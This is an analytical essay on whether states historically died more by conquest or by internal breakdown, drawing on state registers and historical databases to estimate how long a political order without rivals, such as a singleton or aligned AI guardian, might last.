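# Conquest and internal breakdown as causes of state death, and what they imply for a singleton without rivals

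## What counts as the end of a state, and why rivals matter

State death is the end of a state as an independent political unit, whether or not its people and institutions carry on afterwards. Some states die by conquest, when an outside power annexes or colonises all of their territory. Others break down from within, through a coup, a revolt, a war over the succession, a secession or a split into several new states. The difference matters because, if many states died by conquest, their history may be a weaker guide to how long a political order without rivals could last.

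Half the countries on a world map of 1816 no longer exist, as the political scientist Tanisha Fazal noted in *State Death* (2007). Her earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (2004), gives one reason. It compares how long states survived and finds that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer state and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A world with a single political order has no buffer states, so this cause of state death would disappear. Fazal also found that conquest and occupation virtually ceased after 1945, so the danger from other states has varied a good deal even when there were many of them.

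### States, regimes and dynasties

In *State-Making Lessons For International Relations Research* (2019), the political scientist Douglas Lemke uses Miguel Centeno's definition of the state as the "permanent institutional core of political authority on which regimes rest and depend". In practice, this means the courts, tax offices, ministries and armed forces that stay in place when governments change. A regime is the group of people who run a state and the rules they run it by. A dynasty is a line of rulers from one family. Both can end while the state goes on.

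France is a good example. Since 1789 it has had five republics, two empires and a monarchy under two branches of the Bourbon family, which lost the throne in 1830 and 1848 respectively. Polity5, a dataset that scores governments on a scale from autocracy to democracy, divides the years from 1800 onwards into 22 periods (Center for Systemic Peace, *France* country file). Some of these mark small shifts, such as the first time a president had to share power with a prime minister from the opposing side, in 1986. Others mark the end of a regime. In May 1958 the commander of the French forces in Algeria led a mutiny, seized control in Algiers and called for Charles de Gaulle to take over the country. Within three weeks the National Assembly had voted de Gaulle into office by 329 to 224, and by January 1959 France had a new constitution and a new republic. The army had brought down a regime, but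 France was still the same state, with the same territory and debts and very largely the same officials.

The German victory of 1940 is harder to classify. Achieving the Dream's *History of France*, an open textbook, describes France as conquered, with Germany ruling most of the country directly and the collaborationist Vichy government holding the south until 1942. Polity5 gives France its special code for foreign occupation from June 1940 to September 1944. Under the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), which explains a widely used list of states, a country whose government has been driven into exile by war stays on the list only while that government has an independent force of 100,000 or more in active combat. De Gaulle's Free French did not reach that number until 1944. The Mortality of States Index (MOROS), a much longer list from the Centre for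 the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, in its strictest version counts a state as ended only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. By that standard, four years of occupation did not end the French state, but the Polish state did end when its neighbours divided it among themselves in the eighteenth century, because Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

Scholars also disagree about what else counts as state death. For Fazal, a state dies when another state takes it over or when it breaks up into several new ones. In *When States Die*, Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) hold that a state dies when it formally loses control over its foreign policy, even if it keeps its own flag and cabinet. Lemke also includes revolutions that replace a state's institutional core. He therefore counts two Cuban states, one created by decolonisation in the early twentieth century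 and the other by the revolution in the late 1950s. His later book, *How States Die* (Lemke 2025), dates Somalia's death to 1991, though no foreign power had taken it over.

The share of state deaths attributed to conquest depends on which events count. If revolutions count, internal breakdown accounts for a larger share and conquest for a smaller one. Counting only takeovers and break-ups excludes most coups and revolutions, which makes conquest look like a larger part of the danger than it was for the people in power at the time. Defining state death as the end of independence distinguishes the end of a state from the end of a regime. Under this definition, France in 1958 and Cuba in 1959 count as endings of regimes, while Somalia remains disputed.

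### Singletons and guardians

The idea of a singleton, a political order without rivals, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It can contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does, but it cannot have an equal within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies in space could reach it.

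Bostrom also defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. Taken literally, this means that a singleton by definition cannot fall to a revolt. The comparison with past states needs a weaker definition, in which a single agency is at the top and no outside rival can overthrow it, but which leaves open whether the singleton could break down from within. Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", given good enough surveillance and other security technology.

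A guardian is a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people at almost every kind of intellectual work) that is aligned with human interests and protects humanity from catastrophe over long periods. Bostrom's friendly machine could do this if it were so powerful that nothing could threaten it or thwart its plans. If somebody rewrote its goals, the guardian would be gone even if the world order continued without a break, as France did when its regime changed in 1958. The record of regimes, as well as that of states, is therefore relevant to guardians.

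### The subtraction argument

A hazard rate is the probability that something will end in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. A state with a hazard rate of 0.5% has one chance in 200 of ending in the coming year. If the rate never changes, the mean life is one divided by the rate, or 200 years. A state that has already stood for 300 years would then last another 200 on average, the same as a new one. Real states may not have a constant rate, and one purpose of MOROS is to find out whether they grow more fragile with age.

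Estimating the rate for a new case requires a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar enough to learn from. Choosing one for a singleton is hard because closer matches are rarer. MOROS has over 440 states, but nearly all of them had neighbours who could attack them. It also has a subset of 59 empires that each covered more than a million square kilometres, and CSER warns that these may have survived at different rates from states in general. Empires with no rival of their own strength are closer still to a singleton, but there have been very few of them.

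The subtraction argument is meant to get round this. It keeps the large reference class and removes only the endings that required a rival. In an invented example, states have had a constant hazard rate of 0.5% a year, and conquest accounted for 60% of it, or 0.3 percentage points. Everything else accounted for the remaining 0.2. A singleton cannot be conquered, so its hazard rate would be 0.2% a year and its mean life would be 500 years instead of 200.

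In general, if conquest makes up a share *s* of the total hazard *h*, what remains is (1 − *s*)*h*, and the mean life grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The factor rises slowly at first and then very fast, so a good deal depends on the exact share:

| Share of the hazard due to conquest | Hazard left after removing it | Mean life | Chance of lasting 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% a year | 200 years | 8% |
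| 30% | 0.35% a year | 286 years | 17% |
| 60% | 0.20% a year | 500 years | 37% |
| 90% | 0.05% a year | 2,000 years | 78% |

Even the last row is not very reassuring for a guardian that has to last indefinitely. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 0.7% at a hazard of 0.05% a year, and about two in a billion at 0.2%. If the argument is right, having no rivals considerably lengthens a singleton's expected life but does not make it close to permanent. For that, something would also have to lower the internal hazard.

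The arithmetic is simple, but it rests on three questionable assumptions: that endings can be sorted by cause, that the causes are independent, and that the remaining hazard stays the same when the rivals are gone.

Some of the most familiar state deaths are hard to classify as either conquest or internal breakdown. The Center for Systemic Peace counts Czechoslovakia among the voluntary dissolutions, and Germany and Yemen among the unifications or reunifications. East Germany and the two Yemens disappeared as separate states in 1990 without an invasion, but "internal breakdown" is not an obvious description of a merger either. Such cases are relatively rare, so they may not affect the results much. Mixed cases are a bigger problem. Suppose that half of the deaths a historian attributed to conquest came after the state had already fallen apart, and the historian reclassifies them as internal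 breakdown. That change alone reduces the share of conquest from 60% to 30%, and the mean life of the invented singleton from 500 years to 286. Going by CSER's description, MOROS cannot yet be used to settle such questions, because the coding of each ending as collapse, transformation, conquest or dynastic shift was still only planned.

Independence means that the states which fell to conquest were not already more likely than others to break down. If they were, removing the conqueror would often have bought them only a few more years, and subtracting conquests would overstate how much longer states would last without rivals. Lemke gives a reason to expect this. In a 2019 article, he argues that a state survives by its capacity (how well it can govern and raise taxes) and its legitimacy (how far its people accept it), and that a state low in both is closer to death and also less likely to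 win its wars. But Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival, and in his 2025 book Lemke found that state strength is not related to state death and that victories do not go with longer survival. These results do not rule out a common weakness behind both kinds of ending, because a badly divided country can have a strong army. Estimating how much such a weakness would change the figures is a problem for survival statistics.

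The assumption that the internal hazard would stay the same without rivals is probably the most doubtful of the three. Other states are a danger, but they also help keep a state in order. Bostrom lists several ways this happens: a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, others may invade or intervene, its people may emigrate, better technology may filter in from abroad, and a flourishing neighbour may inspire reform or revolution. None of these pressures would act on a bad singleton. Some of them, such as revolution, shorten the life of a regime, so losing them could make a bad order last longer. Rivals can also hold a state together. Lemke cites research by Douglas Gibler, who found that citizens accept more centralised power when a territorial rival threatens their state. Without the threat they might accept less. But foreign powers have also often paid for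 rebellions, as France did in the American colonies, and rebels against a singleton would have no foreign patron.

Some of these effects would raise the internal hazard and others would lower it, and the invented case is sensitive to all of them. If the loss of rivals raised the internal hazard from 0.2% to 0.3% a year, the mean life would be 333 years. At 0.5%, the singleton would last no longer on average than the states before it. If the internal hazard instead fell to 0.1%, because no rival was left to arm rebels, the mean life would be 1,000 years.

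## Registers of states since 1816

The subtraction argument requires a figure for the share of state deaths due to conquest. The obvious source is the lists of states that political scientists keep for the study of war. Compilers of these lists must decide which events count as deaths and which political units to include. A list that omits most of the states European empires conquered will contain too few conquests.

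### Who gets onto the list

The longest-running list comes from the Correlates of War Project, which followers of the British meteorologist and pacifist Lewis Fry Richardson set up in 1963. Richardson had tried to find statistical laws behind the wars of 1820 to 1945. He soon ran into questions of identity, such as whether Germany was the heir of Prussia and whether the Russia of 1923 was the same state as the Russia of 1823 (Kinstler 2026, *איך מדינות מתות*, the Hebrew version of her essay *Falling Off the Map*).

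The Correlates of War Project decides what counts as a state mainly by diplomatic recognition. Under the rules in its *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025), a state before 1920 needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France, headed by at least a chargé d'affaires (a diplomat ranking just below an ambassador or minister). From 1920, a state qualifies by joining the League of Nations or the United Nations, or by having more than 500,000 people and missions from two major powers.

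The list gives dates but no causes. *cow_states*, a packaged copy covering 1816 to 2016, has 243 rows and ten columns for names, codes, a version number, and entry and exit dates. Each row is a period of membership, so a country that disappeared and returned has more than one. The Dominican Republic has two because the United States occupied it from 1916 to 1924, and so do the countries that fell to Germany in the Second World War. Somalia has no exit in 1991, when its government lost control of the country. Kinstler points out that the United States never broke off diplomatic relations with Somalia.

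Recognition by Britain and France was a demanding test in the early nineteenth century. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*, objected that this test excluded entire systems of states that dealt mainly with one another, and that the rules on size kept out many mid-sized states. Their own criteria yielded 363 states, 100 of them new to the literature. Their second version, introduced in *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), lowered the population threshold from 100,000 to 10,000. A state also needs autonomy over a specific population, and its sovereignty must be either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors. The dataset now includes 482 states for 1816 to 2016.

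The difference is greatest at the start of the period. The Correlates of War list has 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. In *Before Colonization* (2025), Butcher and Griffiths count about 219, according to a review in the Asian Review of Books. The older list therefore omits roughly nine in ten of the states that existed then. The two counts converge around the First World War, when colonisation had reached its height. By then, some of the missing states had opened embassies and joined the older list, but many had ceased to exist without ever appearing on it.

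### Fazal's count of deaths

Fazal's 2004 article added causes of death to the Correlates of War list. According to a set of anonymous study notes on the article, a state can die by conquest, by prolonged occupation, by joining a federation or confederation, or by dissolution. A state that later regains its independence counts as a new case, so that hindsight does not affect the coding. The notes list 50 deaths among 202 states. Of these deaths, 35 (70%) were violent, which for Fazal means conquest or occupation.

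Kinstler reports that the 2007 book counts 66 deaths, most of them violent, among 207 states. She writes that all 207 existed in 1816, which cannot be right if the Correlates of War list includes only 23 states for 1820. The number must cover every state that existed at some point over the two centuries. She also lists revolutions and coups among the causes, which does not fit Fazal's definition.

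Fazal revises the Correlates of War list in an appendix to the book, which is probably the main reason the two sets of numbers differ. The number of states rose by only five but the number of deaths rose by 16, so besides lengthening the list, Fazal must have reclassified some endings or replaced some surviving states with others that died. The share of states that died rose from 25% to 32%. These counts come from secondary accounts, so the 70% is best taken as a rough figure.

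Half the countries on the map of 1816 have gone, but only a quarter to a third of all states on the list have died. The overall share is lower because most states joined the list later, many of them after decolonisation. They have had less time to die, and they have existed mostly in the decades after 1945, when conquest was rare.

To test her argument about buffer states, Fazal took pairs of long-term rivals from an existing dataset, drew lines between the outer borders of each pair, and counted any state inside the resulting zone as a buffer, unless an ocean lay between the rivals. She then used a Cox model, a standard method in survival statistics that compares each state that dies with all the others still alive at that moment. According to the study notes, a buffer state was about 2.4 times as likely as another state to die violently in a given year. Alliances made no reliable difference.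 The buffer result held when Fazal excluded the state deaths of the Second World War and when she treated Cold War Europe as a buffer zone.

In *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of *How States Die*, Lemke found strong evidence that being a buffer between two rivals endangers a state, and none that territorial disputes are the underlying cause. Such disputes were a possible cause because Valeriano and Van Benthuysen had argued that they can lead to state death on their own, and they might also be what puts a state between two rivals. Lemke also found that buffer states die more often partly because they lose more of their wars.

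The buffer finding helps to explain which states were in most danger, but accounts for only part of the danger from conquest. Suppose, for illustration, that buffers made up 30% of the states alive in an average year. Since their risk was 2.4 times that of other states, the extra risk would account for about 30% of all violent deaths, and the other 70% would have happened even if no state had been a buffer.

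In the same analysis, buffers were about 3.1 times as likely to die as other states when deaths of every kind were counted, including mergers and dissolutions. This is higher than the figure for violent deaths alone, so the non-violent deaths must have been even more concentrated among buffers. Some apparently peaceful deaths therefore seem to have depended on rivals too. In the extreme case, a state gives itself up to avoid a violent takeover. Kinstler renders Lemke's term for this as "suicide under duress". Lemke's examples are Czechoslovakia, as German forces approached in 1938, and Nagaland, a short-lived breakaway state that agreed in 1975 to become part of India. If the subtraction argument removes only violent conquests, the remaining hazard still includes such cases, although a world without rivals would not have them.

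### The states missing from the older list

*Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) defines six ways a state can end. Colonisation is a takeover by an empire whose territory does not adjoin the state. Conquest or annexation covers other foreign takeovers, and partition is the division of a state by outside powers. Unification is a voluntary merger, dissolution is a break-up, and the sixth category covers everything else. For the subtraction argument, colonisation and partition belong with conquest, because all three require an outside power. Counting only the conquest category would leave out most British and French takeovers in Africa.

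The codebook gives no totals for the six types, but it lists the names and dates of the 120 entries that Butcher and Griffiths added in 2020, which allow a rough estimate. All 120 had ended by 1944. At least 56 ended between 1880 and 1914, when European powers divided up most of Africa and completed their conquests in South-East Asia.

Seventeen of the 120 were small German or Italian states, and most of these were not conquered. Anhalt-Köthen, Anhalt-Bernburg and Hesse-Homburg ended because the ruling line died out and a related house inherited the territory. Nine others are recorded as ending on 18 August 1866, when they signed an alliance with Prussia that led to the North German Confederation. Frankfurt is the clear case of conquest, since Prussia occupied and annexed it that year. Four Māori groupings in New Zealand also look like mergers, since they are recorded as ending on 28 October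 1835, the day a group of chiefs declared their independence as a single state.

That leaves 99 entries, almost all in Africa, Asia or the Pacific. Many fell to European empires and some to closer neighbours: Siam took Vientiane in 1827, the ruler of Kabul took Herat in 1863, and Egypt occupied Harar in 1875. If outside powers ended all 99, and Frankfurt as well, they account for 100 of the 120 entries, or 83%. Adding these to the deaths in Fazal's article gives 135 out of 170, or 79%. This is an upper estimate, because some of the 99 may have collapsed by themselves. The combined share is higher than Fazal's 70% if outside powers ended more than 83 of the 99, which seems likely because so many of the dates fall in the decades of colonial expansion.

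The full dataset would probably move the share further toward that of the African and Asian states, because there are so many of them. Butcher and Griffiths count between 193 and 196 independent states today. If the number was about the same in 2016, about 290 of the 482 entries, or 60%, had ended by then. Fazal's article lists 50 deaths, so the states that the older list left out account for most of the endings, and how they ended largely determines the share.

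The 79% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of state deaths caused by conquest in history generally, partly because each entry counts once, whatever its size, and a state that regains its independence gets a new entry. Eleven of the 120 additions are kingdoms on Bali, and one of them, Gianyar, appears three times between 1816 and 1900. Small kingdoms that repeatedly conquer one another add many conquests to the total, but they are very unlike a singleton.

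Many of the endings were also less complete than "death" suggests. Jaisalmer and Kishangarh in Rajasthan drop out of the dataset in 1818, when their princes accepted British protection, but the princes kept their thrones and their descendants ruled until after Indian independence. In France in 1958, by contrast, the regime changed but the state survived. Fiji's leading chiefs ceded their three-year-old kingdom to Britain in October 1874 with hardly any fighting. Butcher and Griffiths record separately whether a state died violently, and they define violence as the killing of civilians and combatants. Under their definition, unlike Fazal's, a colonial takeover can be non-violent and a break-up can be violent.

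Break-ups are easy to miss in the ISD because a state can lose much of its territory without being counted as dead. For a dissolution, Butcher and Griffiths require that the original state "has to basically disappear", though they admit that the line is fuzzy. Austria-Hungary meets this test, but the Soviet Union does not, because they regard Russia as the same state in a smaller and altered form. The Soviet Union is therefore not counted as a state death, even though it lost its ruling party, its economic system and about half its population. Some of the history of internal breakdown is instead recorded under how new states began, with Belarus, for example, listed as a secession.

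The starting date also matters. The Asian Review of Books reviewer notes that the number of states in South Asia would have risen sharply in the eighteenth century, as the Mughal Empire withdrew. A register that begins in 1816 includes the British takeover of these new states but little of the Mughal retreat that produced them. Sumatra had a similar but smaller breakup early in the nineteenth century, when income from pepper helped Deli and Asahan break away from the sultanate of Siak. Their ISD entries end in the 1860s, when the Dutch were extending their control along the coast.

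Other omissions lead to an undercount of conquests. None of the 120 additions is in the Americas or Australia. According to Kinstler, Fazal wrote that including indigenous nations would make state death look far more frequent in North America and Australia. Nearly all of those additional deaths would be conquests.

### Territorial contenders

In his book, Lemke holds that a state exists wherever state-like organisations control a populated territory, whether or not foreign governments recognise them. He calls the unrecognised ones territorial contenders and has collected data on them going back to 1810. Examples include Somaliland and any rebel movement that can keep the government out of part of the country. Lemke includes them because many theories of state death concern control of territory rather than diplomatic status, so nobody can test those theories fairly using only recognised states.

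Katanga is missing from lists of recognised states, but Lemke's list includes it as a state that lasted about three years and then lost its independence by force. When the Congo became independent from Belgium in 1960, its mineral-rich province of Katanga declared its own independence with Belgian support. United Nations forces moved in the following year, and by 1963 Katanga was part of the Congo again. Kinstler cites an estimate of 110,000 people killed in the conflict.

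Contenders can also cause the death of the state they are fighting. In 1991 Tigrayan forces captured Addis Ababa, and Lemke counts this as the death of the People's Democratic Republic of Ethiopia, although Ethiopia kept its seat at the United Nations. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, who reviewed the book, calls this idea of state death unconventional and questions its limits. If the old state dies when rebels with territory replace the government, perhaps it also dies when people without territory do so, such as army officers who arrest the president and take over the ministries. Such a coup may change a country just as much as a rebel army's victory.

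Lemke's question matters for a singleton, which could lose power in either way. The plotters of a coup at the centre would not need to hold territory first or get outside help. If his rule leaves out such coups, even his broad list covers only part of the internal danger.

Counting contenders also makes it harder to decide what conquest is. Katanga lost its independence to forces from outside its borders, which was conquest from its own point of view but the end of a secession, an internal matter, from the Congo's. Provinces or parts of a singleton's administration could likewise break away and then lose to the centre. Each such defeat would add a conquest to a list like Lemke's, even if the singleton had no rival. The subtraction argument should therefore remove only conquests by a power from outside the whole order and keep wars between a government and its breakaway regions.

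Lemke's results suggest that the definition of a state considerably affects the number of deaths recorded. According to Kinstler's account of Lemke's book, states outside the developed world continued to die after 1945 at roughly the same rate as before, mainly because of attacks by non-state actors. Fazal's list, which uses a narrower definition, includes hardly any violent deaths in the same period.

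### How the definition of death sets the share of conquest

Fazal's article distinguishes four kinds of state death, which are conquest, occupation, federation and dissolution. The first three require a second state, so only dissolution could happen to a singleton. Much the same is true of the ISD, where colonisation, conquest, unification and partition all involve other states. These definitions alone make it very likely that most recorded deaths will have an external cause. Coups and succession wars rarely count as deaths, because the state usually stays on the list.

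So 70% is a reasonable figure for the share of lost independence that was due to force, but not for conquest's share of all the causes that end political orders. The table applies the arithmetic of the subtraction argument, again with a constant hazard, to three ways of counting. The last row adds 50 internal regime endings, an invented number, to the deaths in Fazal's article.

| Endings counted | Due to outside powers | Share | Mean life without them |
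|---|---|---|---|
| Fazal's article | 35 of 50 | 70% | 3.3 times as long |
| Fazal's article and the 120 ISD additions (upper estimate) | 135 of 170 | 79% | 4.9 times as long |
| Fazal's article and 50 regime endings (invented) | 35 of 100 | 35% | 1.5 times as long |

The first and last rows have the same number of conquests, but the last row uses a broader definition of an ending, and under that definition most of the benefit of having no rivals disappears. The broader definition is more relevant to a guardian, which can be lost while the world order around it continues. Fifty is a cautious estimate of regime endings among some 200 states over almost two centuries. France alone had four, in 1830, 1848, 1852 and 1958, and stayed on the Correlates of War list through all of them.

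## Databases of states and crises over five thousand years

A register that begins in 1816 covers only two centuries, and European empires were taking over other states for much of that time. Two other databases go back to the Bronze Age or earlier. MOROS records when states began and ended, so researchers can measure how a state's risk of ending changes with its age. CrisisDB records what happened in each historical crisis, including any conquest or civil war.

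### Whether states age

Luke Kemp, who built MOROS at CSER, started with three surveys of historical empires by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. According to CSER, he then added entries from a four-volume encyclopedia of empires, the Correlates of War Project and Seshat, a large databank of past societies. He took another 22 from specialist works, mostly on Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. He left out 30 entries because their dates were very uncertain or because they may not have been states.

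*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues, 2023) used the data to test whether states become more likely to end as they get older. It applied survival analysis to 324 premodern states, calculating what share of the states that reached each age ended soon afterwards. For example, if 200 states reached the age of 100 and ten of them ended in the next decade, the hazard, or risk of ending, at that age would be about 0.5% a year.

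A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first 200 years and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for millennia. The pattern was similar in premodern Europe, China and the early civilisations of the Americas. In people, by contrast, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), and few live past 100.

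Scheffer and colleagues also compared MOROS with Seshat, but this is only a partial check because MOROS took some of its entries from Seshat. Seshat also divides long histories into periods. It splits the Qing dynasty into an early period (1644–1796) and a late one (1796–1912), although no state ended in 1796. Anyone who wants lifespans from Seshat has to join such periods, and the shape of the curve may depend on how they do it.

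By contrast, Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that an empire's risk of ending stays roughly constant as it ages. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because lifetimes have an exponential distribution when endings are random and independent, as *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) explains in a study of emperors who died violently. In a 2023 chapter, *The Lifespan of Civilizations*, Anders Sandberg considered whether societies age or whether their collapse is "just bad luck".

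Part of the disagreement may come from sample sizes, since there have been far fewer empires than states. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year, rose steadily to 0.5% at the age of 200 and stayed there, a new state would last about 270 years on average, and a state that had already reached 200 would last another 200. A constant hazard of 0.37% would give a new state the same average lifespan. The two cases differ most in the first century, when the rising hazard would end 18% of states and the constant one 31%. Among 324 states, that means 59 endings or 100, too large a gap to be chance. Among the 59 very large empires in MOROS, it means 11 or 18, a gap only about twice the normal random variation, so a study of a few dozen empires could easily miss real ageing.

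The results also depend on the date from which a state's age is counted. Most empires began as smaller states, and a historian may date an empire from when it became large. Seshat's Roman Kingdom begins in 716 BCE, but Rome first won territory overseas in the Middle Republic, which begins in 264 BCE. Counting from the later date leaves out about 450 years. If the risk stops rising after 200 years, an empire that took that long to grow would already face a constant risk at its recorded start. Scheffer and Arbesman could then both be right, Scheffer about states counted from their foundation and Arbesman about empires counted from their rise.

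But the rising curve could also be an artefact of the sources. A kingdom that lasted 20 years leaves fewer inscriptions, coins and ruins than one that lasted 300, so historians are more likely to miss it. The youngest ages would then seem safer than they were. In the invented example, about 60 missing states that ended in their first century would be enough to make a constant hazard look like a rising one in a sample of 324. That many omissions is quite possible, since Butcher and Griffiths added 120 states to their own register in a single revision, and that register covers states that existed in the nineteenth century or later, a period with far better records than the Bronze Age.

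If states age, a singleton's first two centuries would be a poor guide to its later chances of survival. It might seem very stable at first and then become several times as likely to end in any given year. The levelling off would be only slightly reassuring, since the risk would stay at its highest level.

### Why MOROS cannot separate conquest from breakdown

The version of MOROS that CSER describes does not record why states ended, so a conquest, a palace coup that founded a new dynasty and the abandonment of a city can each count as one ending. The Chinese entries are largely dynasties. A researcher quoted by Washington State University said that these lasted at most around 300 years, but another dynasty usually followed, so the Chinese data are closer to a record of regimes than of states.

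The same curve for all causes together could therefore lead to very different predictions for a singleton. The table takes the rising hazard from the example above and removes conquest under two different assumptions. In one case, conquest is a constant risk of 0.1% a year and the internal risk rises from zero to 0.4%. In the other, the internal risk is constant and the risk of conquest rises, perhaps because old states become tempting targets.

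| | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 500 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Mean life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 55% | 12% | 1% | 270 years |
| No conquest, internal risk rises with age | 67% | 20% | 3% | 340 years |
| No conquest, internal risk constant | 82% | 61% | 37% | 1,000 years |

Conquest accounts for 27% of endings in the first case and 73% in the second. In the registers of states since 1816, its share was 70% to 79%, which favours the second case. But those registers leave out most changes of dynasty, which MOROS includes, so conquest's share in MOROS is probably lower.

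Coding the causes of state death would allow a separate curve for each cause. CSER expected Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) to draw on the dataset, but it is unclear whether a version that includes causes has since appeared.

Scheffer and colleagues interpret their result as a loss of resilience. Conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts are the immediate causes of a state's end, but its ability to withstand them may decline over its first two centuries. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, said that outside shocks are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. This would be what statisticians call frailty, a shared weakness that makes the causes of state death dependent on one another. The researchers suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons for the decline, none of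 which requires a rival.

This interpretation is reasonable, but the curve does not establish it. The risk would also rise with age if successful states made more enemies as they expanded, or if their neighbours gradually copied their weapons and methods. A singleton would face neither problem. Lifespans alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, which would require evidence about what changed inside and around each state as it grew older.

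A recent attempt to identify an internal cause has the same difficulty. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) models the territory of 14 empires. Territory grows at the rate *r*(1 − *e*^(*αt*)) a year, where *t* is the number of years since the empire's greatest extent and is negative before it. Long before the peak, the exponential term is close to zero and the empire grows at the rate *r*. At the peak the term equals one and growth stops, and afterwards the empire shrinks faster and faster. The exponential term represents the burden of running the empire, which the paper calls the "chronophage", or time-eater.

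For Britain, the fitted value of *α* is about 7% a year, so the burden doubles roughly every ten years. Roman and colleagues compare this with Britain's Colonial Service, which grew by 5% to 7% a year, from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. In Qing China, state spending grew by about 2% a year, also close to the fitted value for China, but Roman and colleagues attribute the strain on its finances mainly to the cost of fighting internal rebellions. Spending was therefore partly a result of breakdown, so its growth is weak evidence that administrative costs caused the decline.

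The model's equation describes a growing internal burden, but it also fits Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan, Napoleonic France and the Italian Empire, which all lost their conquests in wars against other powers. A good fit therefore cannot show that the cause was internal. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some abrupt losses that they thought were probably due to the way the sources report territory, including the loss of 90% of the Portuguese Empire between 1820 and 1822. But much of that loss was real, because Brazil declared independence in 1822. For a singleton, a sudden secession on this scale may be a greater danger than slow decline.

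### Crises with conquest and crises with civil war

CrisisDB codes causes and consequences separately, but its entries are crises, most of which do not end a state. Seshat's researchers define a crisis as "a period of high societal stress and risk of systemic dysfunction". *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder et al., 2025) describes 168 crises, from prehistory to the industrial age. According to *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), a review of the preprint, the team began with 250 cases and dropped those with too little information. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others lasted more than two centuries.

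The codes cover civil war, conquest, uprisings, epidemics, population loss, the fall of the capital, the break-up of territory, and the killing or removal of rulers. Hoyer, Bennett, Reddish and colleagues (2023), in *Data from: Navigating Polycrisis*, give the scale, on which each item is present, absent, inferred to be present, inferred to be absent, or unknown. The database also lists reforms that followed, such as a new constitution or a wider right to vote. (Transfers of power between rulers have a separate record in Seshat.)

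FJehn reports that about half of the crises involved a civil war and only about 5% involved some kind of collapse. Hoyer and colleagues conclude that there is no typical crisis. The consequences are uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, so knowing that a crisis included an epidemic, for example, does little to help predict whether it also included a conquest.

The open data on Seshat's website contain 169 records. The table shows the results for the first 50, counting inferred cases as present. Fifteen of the 50 have a label marking the end of the polity (an independent political unit of any size), and the second row covers only these. The last column counts conquests by an outside power, based on Seshat's description of each case.

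| | Coded as conquest | Civil war | Both codes | Conquest by an outside power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 crises | 10 (20%) | 30 (60%) | 8 (16%) | 5 (10%) |
| 15 crises labelled as endings | 5 (33%) | 11 (73%) | 4 (27%) | 3 (20%) |

Half of the conquests were internal conflicts. Dmitry Shemyaka's seizure of Moscow from his cousin Vasily II, during a fifteenth-century war over the throne, is coded in Seshat as a conquest. The Qin and Yuan dynasties in China both fell to rebels. The Taiping rebels held Nanjing for years but never overthrew the Qing, and the Hmong rebelled against the Qing state, which already ruled them. The five outside conquests are the British takeovers of the Ashanti Empire and the Garo Hills in India, the Manchu conquest of Ming China, the destruction of the Hittite capital and the colonisation of the Illinois Confederation. Three of these five crises also included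 a civil war.

Some civil wars, such as the one in Katanga, could equally count as conquests. Seshat classes Kamehameha's campaigns in Hawaii as a civil war, although his opponents ruled domains of their own.

The 50 records come in order of the code for revolution, with all the cases where a revolution was present, disputed or unknown first, so they are not a random sample. The remaining 119 probably contain fewer revolutions and may contain more conquests. About half of the crises in the full database had a civil war, compared with 60% here, so the sample seems to lean towards internal conflict.

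Even so, conquest accounts for a much smaller share of the 15 endings than of those in the registers since 1816. Outside powers account for 20% of the 15, and removing that share would lengthen the mean life by only a quarter. Conquest's share is smaller mainly because most of the 15 are endings of dynasties or regimes, such as the fall of the Qing in 1912 and of the Romanovs in 1917. Some are even less final, such as the American Civil War, which counts because Seshat treats the United States before 1865 as a separate polity.

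In the 50 records, ten crises included conquest and 30 included civil war. If the two were unrelated, about six crises would be expected to include both, and eight did, which is well within chance. This lack of correlation between consequences doesn't establish that conquest and internal breakdown are independent, because CrisisDB only covers periods that somebody considered a crisis or near-crisis, and that selection can hide a connection.

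For example, suppose that 400 of 1,000 generations in the history of various states count as crises. There is a civil war in 160 of these crises, a conquest in 50 and both in 20. Within the crises, the two are unrelated, since civil war occurs in 40% of the conquests and in 40% of all the crises. Across all 1,000 generations, however, only 16% have a civil war, so a generation that ends in conquest is two and a half times as likely as the average one to have had a civil war. A researcher who looked only at the crises would miss this. A proper test of independence would also need data on the uneventful periods.

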